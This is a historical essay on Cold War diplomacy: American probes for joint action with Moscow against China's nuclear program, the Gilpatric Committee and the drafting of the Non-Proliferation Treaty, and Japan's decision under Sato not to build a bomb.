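McGeorge Bundy may have been the first senior American to raise joint action with a Soviet official. Over lunch on 17 May 1963, he suggested to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, a "private and serious exchange of views" on China's nuclear program. Dobrynin responded by complaining about the multilateral force (MLF), a proposed fleet of ships carrying nuclear missiles under NATO control. The Americans wanted the MLF to give West Germany and other allies a say in nuclear decisions without letting them build their own bombs. Dobrynin said the plan "did not make it easier" for Moscow to deal with Chinese nuclear ambitions. Bundy replied that it would tie West Germany more closely to NATO and discourage any "adventurous notions" there, but Dobrynin still refused to discuss China.

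On 10 June Kennedy announced that Khrushchev would receive an American envoy to discuss the test ban, and he chose Harriman. Arthur Barber, a Pentagon official under Nitze, prepared a paper for the trip called "Aborting the CHICOM Nuclear Capability" ("Chicom" was official shorthand for Chinese Communist). Barber laid out steps for the two governments to take together. Moscow would begin by trying to persuade Beijing, and if everything else failed, American and Soviet aircraft would bomb a "minimum complex" of Chinese plants. He believed the Soviets would never agree unless Washington dropped or substantially changed the MLF.

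Kennedy was willing to consider that trade. At the White House meeting in June where Foster talked about an "accidental drop" on Chinese facilities, he raised the possibility of "giving up the MLF concept" as part of a non-proliferation agreement. Bundy called the MLF a "bargaining point". Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved for Washington to abandon it, and Kennedy let the matter go.

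Foster later said that Kennedy had been ready to give up the MLF in exchange for Soviet help against China, so Rusk's objection may have kept the United States from making its best offer. Even that offer probably would not have been enough. When Dobrynin turned Bundy down a second time, in 1964, the reasons Burr and Richelson report had nothing to do with Germany.

### Harriman in Moscow

Harriman arrived in Moscow on 14 July 1963. The next day, Kennedy cabled him that even a small Chinese nuclear force "could be very dangerous to us all". He told Harriman to find out Khrushchev's views on limiting or preventing such a force and "his willingness either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action". Historians disagree about what Kennedy meant by "action". Some think he was proposing joint political pressure and, if that failed, force, while others doubt that he had anything specific in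 mind. Given Barber's paper and the talk in the White House that June, Kennedy was probably at least keeping open the possibility of an attack.

The test ban itself went quickly. When Khrushchev met Harriman and the British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, on 15 July, he ruled out inspections on Soviet soil, and they settled for a treaty that would not need them. On 18 July Harriman sent Washington a theory about why Khrushchev wanted the treaty, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks quotes at length. Harriman thought Khrushchev's main concern was his struggle with the Chinese for leadership of the world's communist parties. He believed that Khrushchev, unable to get China to join the ban, would persuade as many other countries as possible to sign and leave China as the only holdout. Harriman thought this would hurt China most among poor countries, where people felt strongly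 about nuclear tests.

This made Khrushchev sound like the partner Kennedy was looking for. He was also friendly on 26 July, the day after the negotiators initialed the treaty. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on Kennedy's conciliatory speech of 10 June records that Khrushchev told Harriman the speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt. But he would not discuss steps against China. He played down the quarrel with Beijing and rejected Harriman's suggestion that a nuclear China could threaten the Soviet Union. He said a bomb would make the Chinese "more restrained", because the country without one always "shouted the loudest".

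Rostow had already written much the same to Harriman on 2 July. Khrushchev may have believed this too, but he had other reasons to say it.

One obstacle was France. Khrushchev would not help to isolate Beijing while an American ally was also refusing the treaty. Early in the talks he had agreed to drop France from the list of original signatories in the Soviet draft, after Harriman accepted that France ought to join later. Washington tried to bring the French in. Kennedy's letter to de Gaulle mentioned possible American nuclear assistance, even though the United States was asking the Soviet Union to help disarm China. Kennedy expected de Gaulle to refuse, and he told Harriman to urge the Russians not to comment when that happened. Neither superpower could bring its own ally into the treaty, and the French refusal gave Khrushchev an argument that Harriman could not answer.

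Khrushchev's standing among the world's communist parties was probably a stronger reason. Officially, China was still a fraternal socialist country. A Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping, the Chinese party's general secretary, had just broken off bitter ideological talks in Moscow, possibly because the Americans were there. Some Soviet leaders were unhappy that the quarrel had gone so far. In a 22 July statement carried by the N.Z. Press Association, China's official news agency accused Washington of "going all out to woo Soviet co-operation" in keeping China from the bomb. If Khrushchev had agreed to joint pressure, he would have proved the Chinese right to the communist parties he was trying to win over.

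Khrushchev and Kennedy both wanted to use the test ban against China, but for different purposes. Khrushchev wanted to win an argument among communists. China's refusal to sign was enough for that and suited him better than a signature. Kennedy wanted to stop China from building a bomb, which the treaty could not do unless the superpowers were prepared to enforce it.

### Dobrynin's second refusal

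The Soviets did accept milder forms of pressure. In October 1963 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told Kennedy that a non-proliferation agreement would make China's political situation "more difficult and delicate". He also insisted, falsely, that the Soviet Union had given the Chinese nothing. Responding to Gromyko's complaints about the MLF, Rusk told him that a country that had "slept with China" could not object if the United States held hands with "Miss Germany".

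As the Chinese test approached, American planners argued about how Moscow would react to an attack. According to Komer's account to Bundy of a planning lunch on 17 September 1964, Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, argued for conventional bombing of the two main plants. Rowen thought that the Soviets would approve privately even if they had to protest in public, and that Washington might win them over beforehand. Rostow thought it more promising to reach a major arms control agreement with Moscow first, because other countries would then more readily accept an attack on a state that refused to join. But he did not expect Khrushchev to agree to one for quite a while. Komer and Rostow also worried that if the United States bombed a rival's nuclear plants, the Soviet Union might later do the same to another country. Harriman wanted serious talks with the Soviets, but only after the presidential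 election in November.

The president approved an approach to Moscow on 15 September. By coincidence, Khrushchev made the first Soviet nuclear threat against China the same day. Replying to Mao's hostile remarks about the Soviet border in the Far East, he warned that Moscow would defend the border with all its means, including "up-to-date weapons of annihilation". Bundy may have taken this as a sign that the Soviets were ready to talk. On 25 September, without waiting for the election, he proposed to Dobrynin a "private and serious talk about what to do about this problem". Dobrynin spoke freely about the split and blamed it on Mao's "personal megalomania", but he seemed to take a Chinese bomb for granted. He said that it had no importance against either superpower and that its psychological effect in Asia did not matter to his government.

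Burr and Richelson think this refusal effectively settled the American argument over attacking China. It is less clear whether Dobrynin meant it. His government had broken its promise to give China a sample bomb in 1959 and had just threatened China with nuclear weapons, so it cared about Chinese power. But for the moment the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none, so Soviet leaders had time to wait.

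### Davydov's question

By 1969 the Soviets were less relaxed. On 2 March Chinese troops fired on a Soviet patrol at Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River that the Russians call Damansky, and killed dozens of soldiers. The Soviets struck back on 15 March, and clashes continued along the border through the summer. An especially bloody one took place on 13 August on the frontier of Xinjiang, the region where China tested its bombs.

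Five days later Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working under diplomatic cover in Washington, met William Stearman, a Vietnam specialist in the State Department's intelligence bureau. Davydov asked how the United States would react if the Soviet Union solved one proliferation problem by attacking China's nuclear facilities. Burr (2001), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*, was the first to publish Stearman's record of the meeting and pointed out that Davydov's question reversed the roles of 1963.

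The State Department cabled its embassies to listen for similar questions. American intelligence agencies had just estimated that there was "at least some chance" of Soviet action against China's nuclear forces, although they thought both sides wanted to avoid a full-scale war. The department's Soviet specialists had discussed a "surgical strike" in June and considered one unlikely because it could not "permanently remove the Chinese military threat". Robert Johnson had made the same objection to an American attack five years earlier.

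On 10 September Secretary of State William Rogers sent Nixon the record of Davydov's meeting. The State Department treated Davydov's question as a "curiosity" and put the chance of a Soviet attack at less than fifty-fifty. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, took it more seriously. He wrote in the margin of a staff memorandum: "I disagree with State analysis. Soviets would not ask such questions lightly."

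Kissinger had recently heard a much more pessimistic assessment from Allen Whiting, the China specialist who had correctly interpreted the Lop Nur test tower in 1964. Whiting thought the large-scale Soviet deployments near the border meant an attack was likely soon, perhaps on China's nuclear plants, and that the fighting could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. He wanted Washington to discourage an attack and to assure the Chinese that it was not working with Moscow.

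Others gave the same advice. On 29 August, academic consultants told the State Department that a Soviet attack could inflame Chinese nationalism and strengthen Mao, and that even a non-nuclear strike would unsettle Asia and Europe. They urged Washington to "avoid any whiff of collusion" with Moscow. Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, made the point in a public speech a few days later. In the 12 September memorandum on which Kissinger wrote his note, John Holdridge and Helmut Sonnenfeldt of his staff warned that the Kremlin might conclude that the United States would quietly accept an attack.

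On 29 September Kissinger told Nixon that the Soviets might be "using us to generate an impression" of secret consultation, and asked for permission to have American diplomats deplore the reports of a planned Soviet attack. Nixon initialed the request, but Burr could not tell whether the instructions ever went out. The instructions may have been unnecessary by then, because Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin had met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport that month, and the two governments soon agreed to negotiate over the border.

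### Was the question meant for Beijing?

Kissinger's worry suggests that Davydov's real audience may instead have been Chinese. If Beijing heard that the Soviets were asking Washington about an attack, it might believe that one was coming and that the Americans would not object. The French foreign minister, Maurice Schumann, told Nixon on 19 September that Moscow was trying to "scare China stiff" so that it would negotiate.

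Considerable evidence supports Schumann. Davydov was one of several Soviet officials who talked about war that summer. In early September the Soviet military attaché in Tehran told an American that Moscow would not hesitate to use nuclear weapons if China attacked with major forces, and a Soviet official at the United Nations spoke of using "larger-than-tactical" weapons. An unofficial Soviet radio broadcast had carried a nuclear threat in March. Moscow also sent the pro-Chinese Australian Communist Party a message so ominous that the party warned others about a Chinese–Russian war. A government preparing a surprise attack would hardly advertise it so widely.

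The threats also seem to have worked. China had insisted that Moscow first admit that the nineteenth-century border agreements were "unequal treaties" forced on a weak China. It dropped this demand when it agreed to talks, and the CIA concluded in November that Beijing had "flinched".

None of this rules out a real plan to attack. Whiting's evidence about Soviet deployments came from classified intelligence, though deploying troops also makes a threat more convincing. Burr leaves open whether Davydov was intimidating the Chinese, testing American reactions to an actual plan, or both. Intimidation explains more of the available evidence, especially the number of channels the Soviets used. If intimidation was the aim, Moscow needed only to make the Chinese believe it had American consent in 1969, even without actual consent or help. The episode would then be weaker evidence that the Soviets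 had come around to Kennedy's idea of joint action. Either way, Washington could follow the advice to stay visibly apart from Moscow, which would discourage a real attack and make a bluff less convincing.

### A note at a concert

The Soviets came closest to proposing an alliance against China during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the first US–Soviet negotiations on limiting long-range nuclear missiles and the defenses against them. At the second round, in Vienna in April 1970, the chief Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, proposed measures to prevent accidental and unauthorized launches and to make war less likely after "provocative attack by a third party". A third country might, for example, fire a missile that one superpower mistook for the other's. According to a telegram printed with Smith (1970), *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation*, Semenov's only concrete example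 was a limit on where missile submarines could patrol, which would have restricted the superpowers and not China.

At a concert that summer, Semenov handed Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, a note with a fuller version of the Soviet proposal. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* of 9 July 1970 records Kissinger telling Dobrynin that it seemed "almost to suggest a form of alliance" against countries that had committed provocative acts. This went well beyond preventing accidents. Either government could use a hotline to explain that a launch was a mistake, but an alliance would require both to agree on who was guilty of provocation and what to do about it.

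Kissinger, a historian of the Congress of Vienna, congratulated Semenov on having picked up some of its tactics. He expected no great difficulty with the proposal's technical arrangements for notifying each other about accidents. He expected more with the cooperative arrangements, because they would significantly change the international situation that had developed since the war.

Dobrynin retreated at once. He said that the delegation in Vienna had drafted the wording, that he had had doubts about it himself, and that the Soviets would not insist on it. But he added that Moscow's main political concern was to reach an agreement on provocative attack, whatever its individual clauses. Later in the conversation, Kissinger said that Nixon had read the note with the greatest care, considered it too important politically for SALT, and thought it should be handled at a higher level, as part of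 an understanding on the fundamental issues between the two countries. Dobrynin evaded this and offered to talk about the Middle East.

Kissinger had neither accepted nor rejected the proposal. He had tried to use Soviet interest in it to get the wider negotiation he had suggested in April. Neither man mentioned China by name in this part of the conversation, but Nixon had done so a few weeks earlier, when Kissinger reported that Moscow might accept a limited agreement allowing missile defenses only against third countries. The source notes in the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970* show that Nixon underlined the sentence and wrote "very significant! China" beside it.

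In September 1971 the two governments signed an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. It required them to notify each other about accidents and unexplained incidents, but did not commit them to act together against anyone.

### What each side stood to gain

This table uses invented numbers to separate the motives in these three rounds. Stopping the Chinese bomb is worth 4 points to each superpower. A government that acts alone loses 5 points in risk and blame, and if they act together, each loses 3. In the last column, Washington also wants a strong China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, so it loses another 5 points if China is disarmed.

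| Who acts against China | Washington | Moscow | Washington, wanting a counterweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Washington alone | −1 | 4 | −6 |
| Moscow alone | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Washington places no value on China as a counterweight, both governments would rather act together than do nothing, but each does better by holding back, whatever the other does. If Moscow acts, Washington gets 1 point by joining in and 4 by watching. If Moscow does nothing, Washington loses a point by acting alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a binding agreement would solve it. But if a strong China is worth more than 1 point to Washington as a counterweight, an agreement does not help, because joint action is worse for Washington than doing nothing. If it is worth more than 4, Washington does not want Moscow to attack even alone.

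The simple version, in which each side waits for the other to act, fits 1963 badly. Kennedy asked Khrushchev to act or to accept American action, and accepting would have given Moscow the 4 points. Khrushchev declined. Either he saw very little value in stopping the Chinese bomb, as he told Harriman, or consent alone would have hurt him more than stopping the bomb would have helped. The second explanation has better evidence, since Beijing was already accusing him of siding with the Americans and he was competing with Mao for the loyalty of other parties. Rowen's prediction that the Soviets would approve in private assumed that they could keep their consent secret. If they could, they had no way to reassure Washington before an attack.

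On 28 August 1969, William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on Kissinger's staff, wrote that a limited Sino-Soviet war was "by no means a disaster" for the United States. He suggested that Soviet strikes might be a "solution" to the problem of China's nuclear weapons. Kissinger called his analysis "1st rate". Burr also cites a controversial thesis by the journalist Patrick Tyler that the Nixon administration was willing to accept a Soviet attack in return for Moscow's help in ending the Vietnam War. Kissinger's request of 29 September counts against this, because a government that wanted the Soviets to attack, or was trading its consent for their help, had no reason to deplore the idea in public.

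That request does not prove that Washington wanted a counterweight, because the consultants gave reasons to oppose a Soviet attack, including disorder in Asia and Europe, that would have held even if China had been useless to the United States. Whiting's advice is better evidence. He told Kissinger that the crisis was an opportunity because China now needed the United States to balance the Soviet Union, and Burr finds that this briefing strongly influenced Kissinger's thinking about an opening to Beijing. By the time of Semenov's note, an alliance with Moscow would have ruined Nixon's chance at that opening. The Soviets probably wanted the alliance partly for this reason, since they could have gained from such a clause even if nobody ever used it.

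Moscow had worried about American dealings with China for years. Under Johnson, the State Department routinely gave Dobrynin detailed records of the ambassadors' talks with the Chinese in Warsaw to calm Soviet suspicions. Sonnenfeldt (1969), in *Expansion of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel and Further Discussions on the Middle East*, described the practice to Kissinger that December, when the Warsaw talks were about to resume. Smith and another senior diplomat, Llewellyn Thompson, had proposed telling Dobrynin before the news became public, but the decision now rested with the White House.

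## How did the superpowers try to stop further spread?

The United States and the Soviet Union never acted together against the Chinese bomb, but less than four years after the test they agreed on a treaty to keep other countries from following China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states and bars all other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. China was one of the five, although it took no part in the negotiations and did not join until 1992.

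### Fear of a chain reaction

Before 1964, American intelligence expected the bomb to spread slowly. A June 1963 estimate found that eight countries could build one but only China seemed to be trying, and it predicted that a Chinese test probably would not lead India to start a weapons program. Presidents could therefore treat each country differently. Eisenhower was willing to help NATO allies get nuclear weapons but could "conceive of nothing worse" than Israel and Egypt having them. Kennedy worried more about the spread of the bomb, yet at the end of 1962 he offered Polaris missiles to Britain and then to France. *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (Miller 2015) argues that this tolerance lasted only as long as officials believed that one new arsenal would not lead to others.

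That belief was already weakening in August 1964, two months before the test. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned that a Chinese bomb would put great pressure on three or four capable countries to build their own, and that their rivals would then follow. It foresaw ten nuclear states, and then possibly twenty.

The Soviet, British and French tests had caused less alarm about further spread. Each of those countries was an established power whose main adversary already had the bomb. China was poor, and no other country in its region had nuclear weapons. Its neighbors might want a bomb for protection or prestige, and the test would strengthen officials there who already favored building one. The test also suggested that a country with modest industry could build a bomb and survive the political consequences.

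Rusk had refused to encourage an Indian bomb in 1961, but in June 1964 he asked whether the US government had seriously considered giving India nuclear weapons once China had them. That November he said he could imagine situations in which it would be desirable for Japan or India to have their own. He also asked officials to study a stockpile of American weapons for use by Asian allies.

### The Gilpatric Committee

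After the test, President Johnson asked for "a higher-level, harder look" at the problem. In November he appointed a committee of ten outsiders under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense. According to Miller, who draws on earlier work by the historian Francis Gavin, the committee weighed four policies. Washington could accept the spread of the bomb and even assist it in some cases, or keep opposing it where that required little sacrifice. It could also take on "substantial costs and risks" to stop the spread, or make stopping it the highest aim of its foreign policy and try to reduce existing arsenals as well.

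Gilpatric opposed exceptions to nonproliferation from the start. In a memorandum of 4 December he warned that an Indian bomb could lead to a Pakistani one, then an Egyptian and an Israeli one, while a Japanese bomb could lead Germany and Italy to build their own. He also wanted a decision on the MLF, the proposed NATO missile fleet, which was still blocking a treaty with Moscow. George Ball, Rusk's deputy, defended the fleet, telling Gilpatric, "We cannot make the Germans into second-class citizens". Ball also proposed a pool of American weapons for India and Japan.

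On 7 January 1965 Rusk told the committee that non-proliferation was not the overriding element in American foreign relations, though it might become that in particular cases. Gilpatric asked how Washington could proceed case by case when "each case has so much impact on others".

The two men could have agreed about India and still disagreed about policy if they differed on how likely other countries were to copy it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an Indian bomb is worth 2 points to Washington as a check on China, but three other countries might follow, and Washington would lose 4 points for each one that did. If each country has a 10 percent chance of following, the expected loss is 3 × 0.1 × 4, or 1.2 points, and Washington comes out ahead by letting India build the bomb. At 40 percent, the expected loss is 4.8 points, and Washington comes out behind. Gilpatric's case against exceptions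 depended on the chance of imitation being high.

McNamara, who had favored a shared nuclear force for Asia in December, sided with Gilpatric that day. He had concluded that nobody could control selective proliferation once it began. The historian Hal Brands, whom Miller cites, thinks his briefing decided the matter.

In its report of 21 January, the committee warned that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return" (Office of the Historian, *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*). It expected an Indian or Japanese bomb to set off a "chain reaction" through Pakistan, Israel and Egypt, after which Germany would be unlikely to abstain. The committee thought this process might begin within months.

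They called for the widest possible treaty against spreading or acquiring nuclear weapons, and did not want the negotiations to wait for a decision on the MLF. They wanted Washington to put strong pressure on important countries to join and to prepare economic penalties for any that decided to build a bomb. They also thought the United States should be ready, if India renounced nuclear weapons, to promise action in response to a nuclear attack on India, perhaps in parallel with the Soviet Union.

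The committee also wanted the superpowers to limit their own arsenals, because it doubted that other countries would forgo nuclear weapons indefinitely while the US–Soviet arms race continued. It proposed cutting long-range missiles and bombers by, for example, 30 percent, and pausing construction of new launchers for long-range and anti-missile missiles. It also raised the possibility of helping the Soviet Union with devices to prevent unauthorized use of its weapons.

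The committee offered much less on China itself. It was ready to proceed with a ban on all nuclear tests without Beijing. But it doubted that anyone could stop the spread of nuclear weapons in the long run until China had "joined the society of nations", and it asked for a high-level review of China policy.

The members described themselves as unanimous in wanting to stop the spread, but they disagreed about the MLF. John McCloy, chairman of the Council on Foreign Relations, had written to Gilpatric on 8 January that abandoning the MLF would be at least as risky as proliferation. The report he signed recorded that several members thought the MLF or something like it might be essential.

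### Why Johnson and Rusk held back

In *Statement by the President to the Members of the Committee*, Johnson (1965) thanked the members for their "patient and searching counsel" but did not reveal what they had advised. A State Department note on the meeting quotes Bundy warning Johnson that Rusk had "real doubts", and that he would probably wish to reserve his position. Two days later Bundy sent the report to senior officials with the president's order not to show it to anyone outside a small group without his approval. Johnson never issued the directive the committee had drafted to carry out its recommendations.

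Germany was probably the main reason for the secrecy. Rusk believed that without the MLF the West Germans would want their own bomb or a joint force with France. Johnson had told his officials in December not to press for a binding agreement on the fleet, but he had not canceled the fleet, and Bonn would have learned from a leak that his advisers were willing to abandon it. The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Secretary of State Rusk* (1965) shows that Rusk and the West German ambassador were nevertheless discussing the report by July.

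Johnson then moved toward the committee's position without announcing it. On 28 June 1965 he ordered the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which shared Gilpatric's views, to draw up a program against the spread of nuclear weapons. By November West German leaders sensed that the MLF was making no progress, and Bundy told the president that a treaty might be possible.

The prospect of an Indian bomb made the issue more urgent. In June 1966 McNamara urged Rusk to reconsider the American position because pressure for a bomb was growing in India. Ball, who had defended nuclear sharing eighteen months earlier, now warned Johnson that India "almost certainly will go nuclear" unless something changed, and that this could start a chain reaction. Johnson said much the same at a National Security Council meeting on 9 June. In September Rusk told Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko that they should act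 "before the horse escaped the stable".

### Articles I and II

By the end of 1966, American and Soviet negotiators had tentatively agreed on the two central articles of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", and from helping other countries make them. Under Article II, the other members promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them.

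The words "any recipient" cover a group of allies as well as a single country, so they ruled out a jointly owned fleet. But the articles do not mention alliances, so the United States could still keep its own warheads in West Germany under American control, as it already did, and consult its allies about using them. NATO set up a Nuclear Planning Group for these consultations, which McNamara said would "end talk of the Multilateral Force".

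Both governments still needed their allies' agreement. The Nonpro Archive's *Intelligence Memorandum* (1967) reports that the Soviets first refused to submit an incomplete draft to the Geneva disarmament conference, then said they were willing to after consulting their allies. West Germany had renounced the production of nuclear weapons in 1954, but it was reluctant to permanently rule out acquiring them by any means while Moscow opposed German reunification. In the National Security Archive's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), American officials call this the "basic unspoken consideration" behind all of Bonn's difficulties with the treaty.

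In August 1967 the superpowers submitted identical drafts with the article on inspections still blank. Western European governments wanted to keep their own inspection system, and agreeing on that article took several more months.

The negotiators also had to define a nuclear power. Under Article IX, a nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified by more than two years. Using a date meant that Washington did not have to name a government it did not recognize, and it excluded India and any other country that had not yet tested. A country that tested later could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons. Because the definition covered other nuclear devices as well as weapons, such a country could not avoid this rule by calling its explosion peaceful.

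### Resolution 255

Countries without the bomb wanted to know who would protect them from a nuclear attack if they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India had particular reason to ask because it had lost a border war to China in 1962. The Gilpatric Committee had considered a direct American promise to India, but the superpowers settled on a weaker assurance to all the treaty's non-nuclear members.

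On 19 June 1968 the UN Security Council passed *Resolution 255 (1968)* by ten votes to none, with India, Pakistan and France among the five members abstaining. The Council recognized that nuclear aggression against a non-nuclear state, or the threat of it, would require immediate action by the Council, and "above all its nuclear-weapon State permanent members". It also welcomed statements by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain that they intended to help any treaty member attacked or threatened in this way.

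Any permanent member of the Security Council could veto a response to an attack. If China attacked India, the Council could respond only if Washington and Moscow agreed at the time and neither Britain nor France objected. The Nationalists on Taiwan held the Chinese seat until 1971, when Beijing took it over and gained the power to veto a response to its own attack. Other governments could defend a victim without the Council, but the resolution did not oblige them to. India never joined the Nonproliferation Treaty.

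### Why the superpowers agreed

Miller argues that the Chinese test made Washington fear "nuclear dominoes", meaning that a bomb in one country greatly raises the chance of a bomb in another. This fear made it sensible to have one rule for every country, even where an ally's bomb might have been useful. His evidence for American motives is strong, because Gilpatric, McNamara and Johnson all gave this reason in private, and Ball gave it after changing his mind.

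The fear that China's test would lead other countries to build nuclear weapons did not automatically lead to a treaty. After the same test, Rusk and McCloy thought that sharing American weapons was the way to keep allies from building their own, and the committee had to reject that argument too. Miller also leaves Soviet motives for later research, so Miller's account does not fully explain a treaty between the two governments.

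The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that each superpower at first saw advantages in arming some of its own allies with nuclear weapons. In their account, both learned from France and China that an ally with a bomb has less need of a protector and becomes harder to control. Each then wanted to hold its allies back, but neither wanted to do so alone while the other armed its friends, so they colluded. Most countries joined the nonproliferation regime willingly, so the superpowers had to coerce only a few.

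The problem that collusion had to solve was evident in February 1963, when Dobrynin told Rusk that if Washington spread nuclear weapons within NATO, Moscow would see that friendly countries received them too. Johnson's order of April 1964 against helping France's nuclear program also fits the collusion account, since he gave it six months before the Chinese test. Kennedy's offer of missiles to France fits less well, because he made it almost three years after France's 1960 test. Coe and Vaynman also find support in a data set of how the superpowers treated countries that stayed out of the treaty or broke it, but this is better evidence of how the superpowers enforced the treaty than of why they wrote it.

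Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue in *A subtle call to greatness* that the rivalry between the superpowers also limited enforcement, because it gave countries outside the treaty chances to evade pressure.

Gavin's *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) treats the NPT as one part of a much older American strategy. He argues that since the nuclear age began, Washington has worked to slow, halt and reverse the spread of the bomb among both friends and enemies, to protect itself from nuclear attack and keep its freedom of action. This explains why Washington would work with its main enemy to restrain West Germany, an ally. But Gavin's account makes American policy look steadier than it was. A 1959 policy statement allowed Eisenhower to give selected allies nuclear information, materials or even weapons. Gavin could reply that sharing was itself a way to discourage independent arsenals, but if sharing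 weapons and refusing to share them both count as inhibition, the theory cannot explain why Washington moved from one to the other.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, writing in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), attributes the change to the growth of Soviet power. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, sharing control of nuclear weapons with allies became too dangerous, and both superpowers wanted to settle matters in Europe. He doubts that quarrels with France or China were decisive, because the Soviets' main concern was "Germany all along".

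The Soviet record supports him on that point. Dobrynin called Germany "the number one problem" in August 1962. In a document Nuti cites, a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said that the treaty was directed against West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. When India tested in 1974, Moscow did not criticize it. By then West Germany had signed the treaty, and a nuclear India could be useful against China.

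The Chinese test seems to have changed American policy much more than Soviet policy. The Soviets had been asking the United States for years to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany. The Americans agreed once they became more worried about an Indian bomb than about offending the West Germans.

### China outside the treaty

Beijing called the negotiations a "hoax" of superpower "collusion" and openly favored the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the New Paradigms Forum's *Negotiating the NPT, 50 Years On*. Outside the treaty, China could keep testing, build as many weapons as it liked and help other countries build theirs. Rusk had told Gromyko in October 1965 that he worried China might help Indonesia in this way.

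The treaty could reduce that danger only by binding the countries that China might help. Article II forbids members to accept nuclear weapons from anyone, including a government outside the treaty. Indonesia eventually joined, but Pakistan did not, and declassified American intelligence indicates that China may have helped it design a bomb. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* lists Argentina, Brazil, France, India, Israel and South Africa among the other countries that stayed out at first. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* notes that the treaty lacked enforcement provisions even for members.

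China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 9 March 1992, more than 27 years after its first nuclear test. France had announced the previous June that it would join, which would have left China as the only recognized nuclear power outside the treaty. Because China had tested before the treaty's 1967 cut-off, it did not have to give up any weapons or open its weapons plants to inspectors. It did have to promise not to help any non-nuclear country build a bomb.

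## Why did Japan not build its own bomb?

Japan was one of the countries most likely to build a bomb in response to China's test. It was close to China, had no diplomatic relations with Beijing, and had the scientists and industry for a weapons program. Late in 1964 its prime minister privately told the American ambassador that having nuclear weapons was common sense. Yet Japan never built any, and in 1976 it ratified the NPT. Its case shows that one country's getting the bomb does not have to lead another to build one. But the Americans who feared that nuclear weapons would spread this way may still have been right to worry, because they worked throughout those years to keep Japan from wanting a bomb.

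### What Sato told Reischauer

Eisaku Sato became prime minister in November 1964, less than a month after the Chinese test. On 29 December, two weeks before his first visit to President Johnson, he spent an hour alone with Edwin Reischauer, the American ambassador. Sato told him that the papers his government had prepared for the visit gave only "surface views" that would do little harm if they leaked. On nuclear weapons, he agreed with the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, that if the other fellow had them, "it was only common sense to have them oneself". He said the Japanese public was not ready for this and would have to be educated, but that the weapons cost less than people assumed and Japanese industry could make them. He hastily added that Japan had none of its old imperial ambitions.

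Reischauer's telegram appears in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1964–1968, Volume XXIX*. He found Sato's frankness refreshing but saw "grave dangers" in it. He thought Sato would need more American "guidance and education" than his cautious predecessor, Hayato Ikeda.

Sato and Johnson met at the White House on 12 January 1965. Johnson said that since Japan had no nuclear weapons and the United States did, the United States would defend Japan with them if necessary. When he asked whether this was what Sato wanted to know, Sato said it was, but that he could not ask it in public. The next day, according to The Japan Times' *Stick to nonnuclear policy* (2008), Sato told McNamara that if China and Japan went to war, he expected the United States to retaliate immediately with nuclear weapons, perhaps from the sea.

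Sato may have wanted a bomb, or he may have mentioned one to get this promise. A report written four weeks before his talk with Reischauer supports the second reading. Kei Wakaizumi, a scholar of international politics, wrote it for the Cabinet Research Office, a small intelligence agency under the cabinet. He argued that a nuclear force able to survive attack by both China and the Soviet Union would cost more than Japan could afford. He recommended that Japan instead get firm confirmation of American nuclear protection, and keep its nuclear industry and rocketry advanced enough to build a bomb if it ever had to. Kishi (2018), in *Deliberations on Japanese Nuclear Policy During the Sato Administration*, finds it hard to believe that the report did not influence Sato.

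Sato got the confirmation that Wakaizumi had recommended seeking, and the American record of the White House meeting does not show him mentioning a Japanese bomb. But he also told Reischauer that Japan must revise its pacifist constitution and rethink its whole defense. This was more than he needed to say to get a promise, and Reischauer believed he meant it.

The 1960 security treaty committed the United States to defend Japan but did not mention nuclear weapons, so Japan's nuclear umbrella depended heavily on presidents' private assurances, which needed renewing. In November 1967 Sato returned to Washington and told Johnson that China might soon be able to threaten Japan with nuclear attack. He asked Johnson to reconfirm the commitment to defend Japan "against any form of attack". According to the State Department record, Johnson reconfirmed it for as long as he was president. He then spent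 much of the meeting pressing Sato to put more money into Asian development and buy $500 million in American securities, a purchase Sato promised to study.

### Three principles and four pillars

A month later, Sato told a committee of the Diet, Japan's parliament, that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or permit their introduction into the country. These became the three non-nuclear principles. On 30 January 1968 he made them one of four pillars of nuclear policy, along with nuclear disarmament, the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and reliance on American nuclear deterrence.

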